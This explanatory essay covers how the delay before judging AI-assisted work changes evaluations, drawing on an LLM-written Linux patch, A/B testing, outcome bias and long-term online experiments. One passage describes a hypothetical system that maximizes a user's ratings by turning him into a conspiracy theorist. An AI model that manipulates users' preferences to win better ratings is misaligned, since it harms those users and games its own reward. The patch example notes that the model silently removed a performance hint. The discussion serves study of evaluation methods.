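# Choosing When to Judge AI-Assisted Work: Short-Term and Long-Term Measures of Quality

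## What it means to judge AI-assisted work at a chosen delay

AI-assisted work is anything a person produces with help from an AI system or hands over to one entirely, such as a computer program, a legal memo or a research plan. People usually judge it at delivery or within hours, by running tests on the code or rating the answer on their screen. Some of what they care about takes much longer to appear, such as whether the code needs repairs, whether the advice turns out well, and whether the people using the tool gain or lose skill. The *horizon* of a judgement is the time between the work's delivery and the judgement. Early and late judgements often agree, but they may not, so anyone who designs or reads an evaluation has to know its horizon.

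### A Linux patch at four horizons

In March 2025 Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), submitted a patch to the code that traces what a running system is doing. The patch replaced a hand-built hash table, a structure for fast lookups, with the kernel's standard one, adding 7 lines and removing 12. Levin, in *[PATCH] tracing*, said the patch was meant to make the code simpler and easier to maintain. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text and code, had written the whole patch, including its description. Levin said so in a conference talk that June, which Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*.

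The question at delivery was whether the code worked, and Levin, who had tested and reviewed it, considered it correct and efficient. The next question, at review, was whether the project should take it. Rostedt (2025), in *[for-next][PATCH 05/10] tracing*, described it as mostly a clean-up and asked Levin to redo it on top of newer code because it conflicted slightly with other work. The patch went into Linux 6.15.

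An evaluator checking a month after the merge would ask whether the patch had broken anything and whether anyone had needed to repair or revert it, and the patch would probably have passed. Its fault came to light only in late June, when readers of Corbet's article looked at the code. The old table was marked `__read_mostly`, a performance hint that makes the kernel store rarely changed data separately. The model had removed the hint without mention, although the standard library has a variant that keeps it. One reader called this a minor mistake and thought that removing the hint might even be an improvement under newer kernel guidelines. The maintainer who merged the patch, writing as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, had missed the change, having assumed that Levin wrote the code and would not have removed the hint silently. Levin, who also wrote the standard hash table that the patch switches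 to, missed it too.

After a year, an evaluator can judge whether the patch made the code "more maintainable", as described. No test at delivery could have settled that, because it is a claim about the future. The evaluator would have to look at how often developers changed that code afterwards, how long each change took them, and whether the missing hint ever caused anyone a problem.

### Measures, outcomes and effects

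A passed test and a reviewer's approval are *early measures*, which an evaluator can collect at delivery or soon after. Maintenance cost is a *late outcome* because nobody can observe it until the work has been in use.

Neither one shows what the AI contributed. It is tempting to put the lost hint down to the LLM, and one of Corbet's readers supposed that a human would have been less likely to lose it. But Levin had made the same conversion in 2012, before LLMs, and Levin, in *[PATCH 16/16] tracing output*, dropped the same hint. One old patch says little about how often humans and models make this mistake. It does show why an evaluation needs a comparison. The quantity of interest is the *treatment effect*, the difference that an AI tool, or a change to it, makes to an outcome compared with not having it. For a delay *d* after delivery, it is

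τ(*d*) = the average of [outcome at *d* with AI − outcome at *d* without AI].

Writing the delay into the formula matters because the effect can change over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves a programmer three hours on a feature, but the feature then needs one extra hour of repair every month. Counted in hours saved, the effect is +3 at delivery, 0 after three months and −3 after six. An evaluator who stops after one month will accurately report two hours saved. If the feature needs no extra repair, the effect stays at +3 and the measurement at delivery is enough. But an evaluator can't tell the two cases apart at delivery, because the effect is +3 in both.

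For any piece of work, only one of the two outcomes in the formula happens, because the programmer either used the assistant or did not. The standard solution is a *randomized experiment*, which technology companies call an *A/B test*. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a test that assigns users at random to two or more conditions. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by luck, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the treatment effect.

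If a company tests a tool for two weeks and then gives it to everyone, it can't use that test to compute the effect at six months, because no group is left without the tool to compare against. To measure that effect, it needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that goes without the new tool or change for a long time.

Without a holdout, evaluators often use a *proxy*, an early measure that stands in for a late outcome. Whether a measure is a proxy depends on how it is used. A passed test is direct evidence that code works today, but it becomes a proxy when someone uses it to predict that the code will be easy to maintain. That prediction needs its own evidence.

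### A different quantity with a similar name

AI researchers already use the phrase "time horizon" for a measure from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this *task-completion time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. It is unrelated to the delay between delivering work and judging it.

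They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work. Skilled professionals attempted most of these against the clock, which gave each task a human duration *t*; for a small share the researchers estimated *t* themselves. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

probability of success = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)),

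where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the number they were after. When a task's human duration *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. So *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. OpenAI's model o3 came out at around 110 minutes, and GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds. Newer models have gone far beyond that: by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

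The number uses the time a task takes humans as a gauge of its difficulty. People misread it in more than one way, and a note by one of its main creators, METR (2026), first corrects the belief that it is the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than humans do.

METR's task-completion time horizon measures the length of tasks, not the delay before the work is judged. Seven of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used take a human eight hours, but a program scores the result when the attempt ends, so the horizon of judgement is close to zero. Levin's patch changed only 19 lines, but it raises a question that takes a year to answer. A model with a time horizon of a month could produce work that nobody can maintain or work that lasts for a decade, and METR's figure would be the same. METR does report that agents score substantially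 lower when graders assess the work as a whole instead of by algorithm, but both measures are taken early and don't show how the work holds up later.

### Output, person and process

An evaluator also has to decide what to judge. The obvious choice is the *output*, such as code, an answer or a plan. Its later outcomes include repairs, failures and decisions the user regrets. How long faults last matters as well as how many there are. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that a fault someone fixes quickly has very different consequences from one that remains for months. For code, the evidence on these outcomes is mixed. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports little extra instability at first but more follow-up changes later, while Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*,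 found that the conclusion can depend on how researchers measure.

The person who used the AI has to be judged separately from the work. Someone can deliver excellent work with an assistant and learn nothing from it, and the output will not show this. The late outcome to measure is *unassisted performance*, which is how well the person does the task without AI after having worked with it. Corbet's readers disagreed about this outcome. One predicted a shortage of new kernel reviewers, because junior developers who rely on an LLM to understand the code will not learn enough to review it. Another replied that juniors who check an LLM's output before submitting it get practice at reading code, and might become reviewers sooner. Both predictions are plausible, and we cannot tell which is right by inspecting today's patches.

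The last thing one can judge is the *process*, meaning how a team or organization works once it has adopted AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

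The company reached its target only in the tenth month, so a judgment after one month would have found almost no effect. Output held up on the available measures, as the rates of reverted changes and later fixes both stayed flat. The review process changed a good deal. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Review is also one of the ways colleagues learn each other's code, as He and colleagues note, so developers may have lost some of that learning. Merge counts and revert rates would not show such a loss, and the study does not measure it.

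The same case shows that it can be unclear when to start measuring the delay. For a patch, the delay can start at delivery, but for an organization it could start on several dates, including the day of the announcement or the day each employee first opens the tool. In this company, output per developer barely changed at the announcement, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. He et al. therefore counted months from each developer's own start. Because those starts were not randomized, they consider the evidence for a link between AI use and output strong, but the exact size of the effect uncertain.

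### How long evaluations run, and why few run long

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an evaluation card, a short form on which researchers record what they evaluated, how, with whom, over what period, and how they checked the evaluation itself. It sorts evaluations by duration into three scales, adapted from earlier work on the time scales of human action.

| Time scale | Span | What evaluators can observe | Example from the systems reviewed |
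|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Milliseconds to seconds | Logged interactions, automated benchmark scores | Number of clicks |
| Short-term | Minutes to hours | What users do and think within one bounded session | One-hour usability study |
| Long-term | Days to years | Changes in behaviour, trust and understanding of the system | Six-month public deployment |

Ma and colleagues applied the card to 39 LLM-based systems from papers published between January 2022 and September 2024. Only two of the papers studied how people used the system in a real-world deployment. One of those trials lasted three days and the other more than six months, but both count as "long-term" on the card. That category is too broad for designing an evaluation, so it would help if evaluators who use the card also recorded the actual number of days.

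The card also records how long the evaluation runs, which can differ from the horizon. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* ran an automatic fault scanner over the latest version of files that AI had changed earlier. Such a scan is quick, but its horizon is the time since the AI's change. When good records exist, judging work long after it was done does not always require a long study.

Usually, though, measuring long-term results means waiting, which Ma and colleagues say takes time and money and leads some participants to drop out. Drop-out is especially damaging when it follows a pattern. If the people who dislike a tool leave the study, the results from those who remain will make it look good. Companies with millions of users face a similar problem. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical experiments on online platforms last between three days and three months, while the companies running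 them mostly care about quarterly or yearly results. Running a long experiment means maintaining two versions of a product and withholding what may be the better one from some users.

AI tools are also hard to judge over long periods because they keep changing, and a tool studied for a year may be gone by the time the results arrive. During the 28 months that He and colleagues studied, the company switched coding assistants and there were three major model releases. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem with long experiments in general, many of which end up testing a sequence of changes instead of one fixed change.

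Short evaluations can still mislead. People often behave differently with a tool simply because it is new, and a one-hour session captures only that early behavior. Habit may also explain part of the shortage of long-term evaluations. When Ma and colleagues asked two researchers who had led reviewed papers to fill in the card for their own systems, both then talked about adding a long-term deployment, although the only prompt was the card's line for duration. Two people are a small sample.

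Evaluators will tend to use whichever horizon is easiest to measure unless they take their decisions in order. The first decision is the horizon itself, which depends on what the evaluator has to decide, so people facing different decisions will disagree about it. The evaluator then checks how similar effects have behaved over time, because a short study may be enough where early and late results usually agree. It makes sense to pick measures only after this, and they will differ for an output, a person and a process. If the measures include a late outcome, the evaluator must either collect it, by waiting or from records, or predict it from proxies. Somebody then has to combine the results from different horizons into one decision, which includes judging how much repair next year is acceptable in exchange for faster delivery today.

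## Choosing the horizon that matters for the decision

The right horizon varies between evaluations because the benefits and drawbacks of AI-assisted work arrive at different times and fall on different people. Suppose a programmer uses an assistant to write a feature and finishes early. Within days, the reviewer has more code to read. If the code is hard to change, the maintainer may have extra work for years. Customers get the feature sooner and find out later whether it breaks. An evaluator who asks the programmer this week and another who asks the maintainer next year can reach opposite verdicts even if both measure accurately.

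A manager who must renew a licence next month and an architect planning a system that will run for ten years need different horizons, even for the same tool. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they are answering different questions.

### When one person gives two answers

The problem remains even when one person experiences all the benefits and drawbacks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host must decide whether to refill it, but can't tell by watching whether the guest loves chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away. The paper is about online platforms, which infer what users want from what they do. A company that rates its chatbot by how long people keep chatting is in the same position as the host.

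Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive: with probability *p* the current item tempts it, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. System 2 looks ahead. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and for every item it gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Once its interest has gone it wants to leave, but it has to wait until an item fails to tempt system 1. This gives

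expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value to system 2 = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both lines, the first term covers the items system 2 wanted and the second term covers the rest. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

When *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, a user who faces no temptation (*p* = 0) consumes five items and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more tempting, raising *p* to 0.8, the user consumes nine items but gains only 1. At *p* = 5/6 the user consumes ten items and gains nothing, and beyond that point the user quits. If the platform instead makes its content more interesting, raising *q* to 0.9 and leaving *p* at zero, the user also consumes ten items but gains 10. A platform that only counts items can't distinguish this case from the one in which the user consumes ten items and gains nothing. When *p*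 is zero, however, usage rises and falls with the user's gain, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users to find out which situation a platform is in.

They assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, and people can reasonably reject that assumption. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) consider several rules for deciding which of a person's successive selves has authority. A rule could favour the present self, or the first self, as if it had signed a contract on behalf of the later ones. It could also favour the preference the person held most often, or give more weight to the years in which the person was most reasonable, although people disagree about which years of their own lives those were. Mitrouchev and Buonomo find all of these rules arbitrary. They also quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points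 out that something people do on impulse may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they regret it afterwards.

An AI system creates a further difficulty when it changes the preferences by which its user later judges it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but, once converted, rates each further one at +100. The total is positive after three exposures, so a system trained to maximize the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him, and he would report being satisfied in a late survey. Training on Bob's initial preferences would not solve the problem in general, since it can lock in views that a person would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways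 of deciding which preferences should count, and each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

Reflection can also mislead in more ordinary ways. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) describes a gap between why people say they want help with emails and what actually drives their preferences. It proposes two explanations: urgent emails are easy to recall, and wanting help with an urgent email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort.

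A later rating should count for more when it rests on a fact that the earlier one lacked, as when a user marks down a recipe after cooking it and finding that a step was missing. If only the user's tastes have changed, it is hard to call either rating the correct one. These cases are difficult to tell apart in practice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of chatbot answers at the time and again about two days later. They do not treat either rating as the correct one, and they could not fully separate better judgement from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it.

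### Good decisions with bad results

A *hindsight rating*, which a user gives after seeing the consequences of acting on an AI's output, reflects more information than a rating at delivery, but also more luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed that people are bad at separating the two.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students judged medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The physician had the same information in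 both versions, and the instructions asked students to judge the thinking behind the decision. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said outcomes should not count. Four said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. Another experiment made that kind of suspicion less likely. It asked 111 people to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 each for the participant and that student. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card is evidence that the mystery deck is short of red ones. The student who switched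 after losing had therefore made the better decision. Yet of the 29 people who read that the student lost both times, 12 became less willing to let that student choose for them and three became more willing. Of the 29 who read that the student won both times, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 participants, this time without showing anyone both outcomes, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

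Much AI advice is a bet. Edwards, a decision theorist whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet." A chatbot can recommend the better of two treatments or investments, and the user can still get a bad result. If an evaluator then asks the user how good the advice was, the user will probably rate it lower because of that result.

Outcomes are still useful. Baron and Hershey accept that we can learn from an outcome about things the decision-maker knew and we did not. We can also use outcomes to correct our estimate of the odds if similar decisions come up repeatedly. One death after the bypass operation is almost no evidence about whether the 8% risk estimate was right, but twenty deaths in a hundred operations would mean that it was almost certainly wrong for those patients. An evaluator of AI advice should therefore collect outcomes over many cases. To judge a single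 answer, it is better to ask graders to work from what was known at the time, without telling them what happened next.

Random variation also accumulates over time. Suppose that outside events, such as a reorganization or a shift in the market, change a project's results by an independent random amount each month. The spread of the sum of these changes after *d* months grows with the square root of *d*. If an AI tool's treatment effect stays constant, an evaluator will need about twelve times as many projects to detect it after a year as after a month. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair but doesn't remove this noise. If the effect instead grows steadily, as it would when AI-assisted work needs extra upkeep every month, it outgrows the noise, and waiting makes it easier to detect.

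### A procedure and a worked example

These difficulties don't prevent a sensible choice of horizon. They mean that the evaluator has to start from the decision:

1. Name the decision, the person who makes it and the date by which they must make it.
2. List the consequences that could change the decision. For each one, note who bears it and when it will show.
3. Estimate how long people will go on using the work.
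4. Choose the shortest horizon that captures most of the value at stake.

If that horizon runs past the deadline, the evaluator needs a forecast, or the decision-maker has to accept a provisional choice.

Consider a team choosing between two AI tools for writing internal scripts. Compared with writing a script by hand, tool A saves 10 hours at once and then costs 2 extra hours of upkeep a month. Tool B saves 4 hours and costs half an hour a month. After *T* months of use, the net gains in hours are

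A: 10 − 2*T*

B: 4 − 0.5*T*.

The lines cross at four months, where 6 = 1.5*T* and each tool is 2 hours ahead of hand-written work. A leads before that point and B leads after it. A test at delivery would favour A by 6 hours, and a test after a year would favour B by 12. Both tests would be correct, but after a year A would be 14 hours behind hand-written work and B would be 2 hours behind, so the team would have done better to write the script by hand.

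To choose between these answers, the team needs to know how long its scripts last. Suppose it discards a constant share *h* of them each month. The chance that a script is still in use in month *k* is (1 − *h*)^(*k* − 1), and adding these chances over all months gives an expected life of 1/*h* months. (The term 1/(1 − *q*) in the model of platform users comes from the same sum, with 1 − *q* as the chance of losing interest.) Upkeep here grows in proportion to time, so we can replace *T* with the expected life. Tool A is better when 10 − 2/*h* exceeds 4 − 0.5/*h*, that is, when *h* is above 25%.

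| Share discarded each month | Expected life | Net gain, A | Net gain, B | Best choice | Months until 90% of expected upkeep has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 6 hours | 3 hours | A | 4 |
| 25% | 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours | A or B | 8 |
| 20% | 5 months | 0 hours | 1.5 hours | B | 11 |
| 10% | 10 months | −10 hours | −1 hour | By hand | 22 |

The last column gives one way to apply the fourth step. A team that discards half its scripts every month has little reason to look beyond four months, because few scripts will be left to maintain. A team that discards a tenth has to consider nearly two years, but it may not have to keep records for that long. If upkeep really is constant, the team could estimate the monthly rate from a month or two of records and multiply it by the scripts' expected life. This doesn't work if upkeep increases as the scripts age.

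An average lifetime can also hide a split between short-lived and long-lived scripts. Suppose four in five scripts last one month and the fifth lasts 21 months. The average is five months, so B is the better choice if the team has to use one tool for everything. But if the team can tell in advance which scripts will last, it should judge each group over its own horizon. It should then use A for the short-lived scripts, where A gains 8 hours per script against B's 3.5, and write the long-lived ones by hand.

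So far an hour next year has counted the same as an hour today. Many people would count it for less, since they can put an hour saved now to use straight away. *Discounting* expresses this with a rate *r*: an hour that arrives *t* months from now is worth

1/(1 + *r*)^*t*

hours today. If the team pays *c* hours of upkeep at the end of each month that a script is in use, the expected cost in today's hours is

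*c*(1/(1 + *r*) + (1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*)² + (1 − *h*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …) = *c*/(*h* + *r*).

Discounting works like a higher discard rate, so A is now better when *h* + *r* exceeds 25%. This makes little difference in this example, because a rate of 1% a month, or nearly 13% a year, lowers the threshold for *h* only from 25% to 24%. If the team never discarded the script, A would be better only if people valued an hour today more than 14 hours in a year's time. The horizon here depends mainly on how long the work is expected to last, so an evaluator with limited time should estimate that before debating the discount rate.

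Discounting also raises an ethical question, because the person who saves the 10 hours may not be the one who does the upkeep. After three months, A's net saving is 4 hours and B's is 2.5, but the maintainer has spent 6 hours on A's script and would have spent only 1.5 on B's. A high discount rate gives the maintainer's later hours less weight, which is hard to defend if the rate only reflects the author's impatience. Even adding up everyone's hours is a choice to weight them equally, and the team should make that choice openly.

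### When an early verdict is the better one

For much AI-assisted work, evaluators should not wait as long as possible before judging quality. If someone asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant for tonight, or to write a script to clean one dataset, almost all the consequences appear within a day.

Waiting also has a downside, even when the late outcomes matter. Suppose the team in the example writes ten scripts a month and discards 40% of those in use each month. A then gains 5 hours per script and B gains 2.75. If the team stays with B during the study, it gives up 22.5 hours a month. Three more months would take that to 67.5 hours, which is worthwhile only if both tools are still around by then and the extra evidence has a fair chance of preventing a larger loss.

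Early results are also easier to interpret. Sigerson and colleagues list several reasons why an effect may drift during a long experiment, including the season, the novelty of a change and users making purchases earlier than they otherwise would have. Algorithms can also change during the experiment as they learn from new data, without anyone editing them. An evaluator can usually say what caused a difference between two groups after two weeks, but a difference measured after a year is much harder to trace to one feature of one tool, even though it may be just as real.

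Short tests also let a team try more changes in the same time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, which would be impossible if each one took a year and needed its own users. A small team that can test only one change at a time could use 24 weeks for one long test or twelve two-week tests. If a third of the changes are improvements, the team would find about four with the short tests and have a one-in-three chance of finding one with the long test. At that rate, it can tolerate some misleading early results, provided that none of them does serious damage. In 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. However, two months is still short compared with the life of most software, and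 a change to a streaming service is not much like a change to a codebase.

The damage from an early mistake depends largely on whether the team can undo it. Dropping a tool is usually easy, so a team can adopt one on early evidence and review the choice later. The work already produced with the tool is harder to undo. If the team abandons tool A after four months, it stops creating scripts that are hard to maintain, but it still has to maintain or replace the ones it has.

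## How measured effects change with delay, and how often they reverse

A team that adopts a tool on early evidence assumes that the effect it measured will last. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the *effect trajectory*, meaning how a treatment effect grows, fades or changes sign as the delay before measurement lengthens. Most of the public evidence on trajectories comes from online platforms, which can assign millions of users at random and track the same behaviour for months or years. These platforms measure clicks, visits and hours of use, not whether a program is still easy to change, so their results apply to AI-assisted work only by analogy.

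### Shapes and causes

A simple curve covers most of the shapes. Suppose an effect starts at τ₀, eventually settles at τ∞, and closes half of the remaining gap every *h* months. After *d* months it is

τ(*d*) = τ∞ + (τ₀ − τ∞) · 2^(−*d*/*h*).

If τ₀ and τ∞ are equal, the effect is stable and it doesn't matter when it is measured. If they have the same sign, the effect fades when τ∞ is closer to zero than τ₀ and grows when it is further away. If they have opposite signs, there is a *sign reversal*. For example, an effect that starts at +3 and settles at −1 reaches zero after two half-lives. With a half-life of one month, a test at six weeks would still show a small gain.

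Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found curves of this kind at Google. They tracked people's willingness to click on search ads under ten changes to the number and ranking of the ads. In each group, willingness moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out that a test shows the final size of an effect only if the effect has leveled off by the time the test ends. Facebook once gave some users a feed sorted mainly by time instead of by predicted interest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. The experiment therefore showed the direction of the effect but not its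 eventual size.

Effects often fade because people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which experimenters call a *novelty effect*. Users can also learn to ignore a feature. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of notifications, which people respond to at first and later ignore or disable. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges (the small markers on an app's icon) at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but by only 2.5% in the long run. Pinterest would have kept the badges on either figure, but anyone planning around the 7% would have expected nearly three times the lasting gain.

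Learning can also make an effect grow. When a website changes its navigation, experienced users may be slower until they get used to it, so an early test underrates the new design. This is called a *primacy effect*. The same may well happen with AI tools. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output kept rising as they used AI more.

The best-documented effect that grows over time is a harmful one. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a 21-month experiment, begun in June 2014, on nearly 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora assigned listeners to three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8%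 more.

These gaps grew slowly. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three. Pandora had phased in the new ad levels over six weeks, which may explain a slow start, but the effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a subtle change and that they adjust their habits gradually.

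How long an effect takes to settle depends on the outcome being measured as well as the change being tested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment that varied the ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

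Some effects start late because they depend on an event that happens only later. If subscribers decide every 30 days whether to renew, a two-week test will miss many of their decisions. Similarly, code that is hard to change causes no extra work until somebody has to change it. The extra work may then keep accumulating, as it did for the invented assistant that added an hour of repair every month. The curve above doesn't describe that case, because the total loss never levels off while the work is in use.

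Lost trust can turn a gain into a loss. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. To see why this could not last, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into factors:

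queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

Bad search results raise queries per session at once, but dissatisfied people come back less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that queries per session jump by 10% and sessions per user then fall by 1% a month. After *d* months, total queries per original user are 1.10 × 0.99^*d* times their old level, so they stay above that level for nine months and drop below it in the tenth. Sigerson and colleagues cite another experiment in which Bing deliberately degraded its results. Users worked harder on their queries at first but gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

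An effect can also reverse when a change pulls demand forward. If a discount persuades 20 customers to buy a licence this month instead of next month, the effect on monthly sales is +20 and then −20, and the effect on total sales ends at zero. Evaluators therefore need to say whether they are counting each month separately or adding the months up.

### How often the sign changes

The best evidence on how often effects reverse comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which is based on a workshop where Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants did not see sign reversals as a prevalent concern. They also agreed that published work probably overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story.

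The public evidence they cite points the same way. Besides the Netflix comparison of two-week and two-month decisions, it includes a Google finding that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. More often, a significant effect became stronger in its original direction.

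The size of an effect is much less dependable than its sign. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) compared the 7-day and 14-day results of the company's experiments for effects that were statistically significant after the first week. In 9% of cases, the 14-day result fell outside the first week's 95% confidence interval, the range analysts tend to treat as probably containing the right answer. For simple averages, this would happen only about 0.6% of the time if nothing had changed between the weeks. Some effects moved steadily in one direction and others jumped up and down from day to day, so novelty and learning cannot be the only causes.

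Measures of user retention are especially slow to settle. Workshop participants estimated that the effect of ranking changes on the number of daily social media users has a half-life of around one month. If such an effect starts at zero and follows the curve above, a half-month test would show only 29% of the long-term effect, and a three-month test would show 88%.

Participants said reversals are more likely in content quality, aggressive monetization and pricing. In one case about content quality, Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer *quality signals*, the scores that push down items such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them. After two years, they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from an internal Facebook document and the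 late one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the rank of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. When Facebook began to send users only the notifications it considered relevant, time spent also fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The likely explanation in all three cases is that low-quality material attracts attention at first but makes people less inclined to return, although the published accounts include no direct test of this.

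In monetization, participants pointed to games that press players to spend, which raises revenue until the players leave. A short test of advertising may likewise mislead, because *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people learn to notice or ignore ads depending on the quality of those they have already seen. Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. At Pandora, heavy advertising reduced listening by a growing amount, with no reversal, so it does not always look good at first, at least when the measure is use rather than revenue.

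The pricing cases come from Airbnb, where guests may book a night months ahead or at the last minute. A short test of a new pricing method covers only part of that booking period. Airbnb found that the short-run effect can therefore have a different sign from the long-run one.

The claim that reversals are rare is based on the shared judgement of experienced practitioners, not a count, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. They could confirm only that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Because long tests are expensive, companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes, and these may not behave like ordinary changes.

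Teams also stop tests that are going badly. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this because they see little value in extending an experiment that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. The advice makes sense if most bad effects get worse. But a team that followed it strictly could have abandoned YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos at three weeks, and nobody would have seen watch time recover. Early stopping therefore hides some reversals from bad to good, while others get published because they are surprising, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

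These results also do not show how often reversals occur with AI systems. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as a setting where a similar problem may exist. If the analogy holds, the riskiest changes are those that make an answer more attractive without making it better, since they most resemble the cases about content quality. There is less reason to expect a reversal from a change that only delivers the same answers faster.

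### Checking that time is the cause

An apparent trend in an effect may be only noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph in which an effect starts well below zero, climbs steeply for four days and seems about to become positive. The data came from an *A/A test*, in which both groups receive the same product, so the true effect was zero throughout. With a steady flow of new users, random error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so a result after one day is about 4.6 (√21) times as uncertain as one after 21 days. If there is no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of 21-day results. As more data arrive, the running average drifts back towards zero, which someone hoping for good news can easily mistake for a trend. It is safer to plot the effect for each day or week separately and look for a consistent rise or fall.

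Even when a change is too large to be due to chance, the delay may not have caused it. Measurements taken at different times usually also differ in what the evaluator measures, who judges, and which people or pieces of work are included. Before attributing the change to the delay, the evaluator should hold these constant and vary only the delay.

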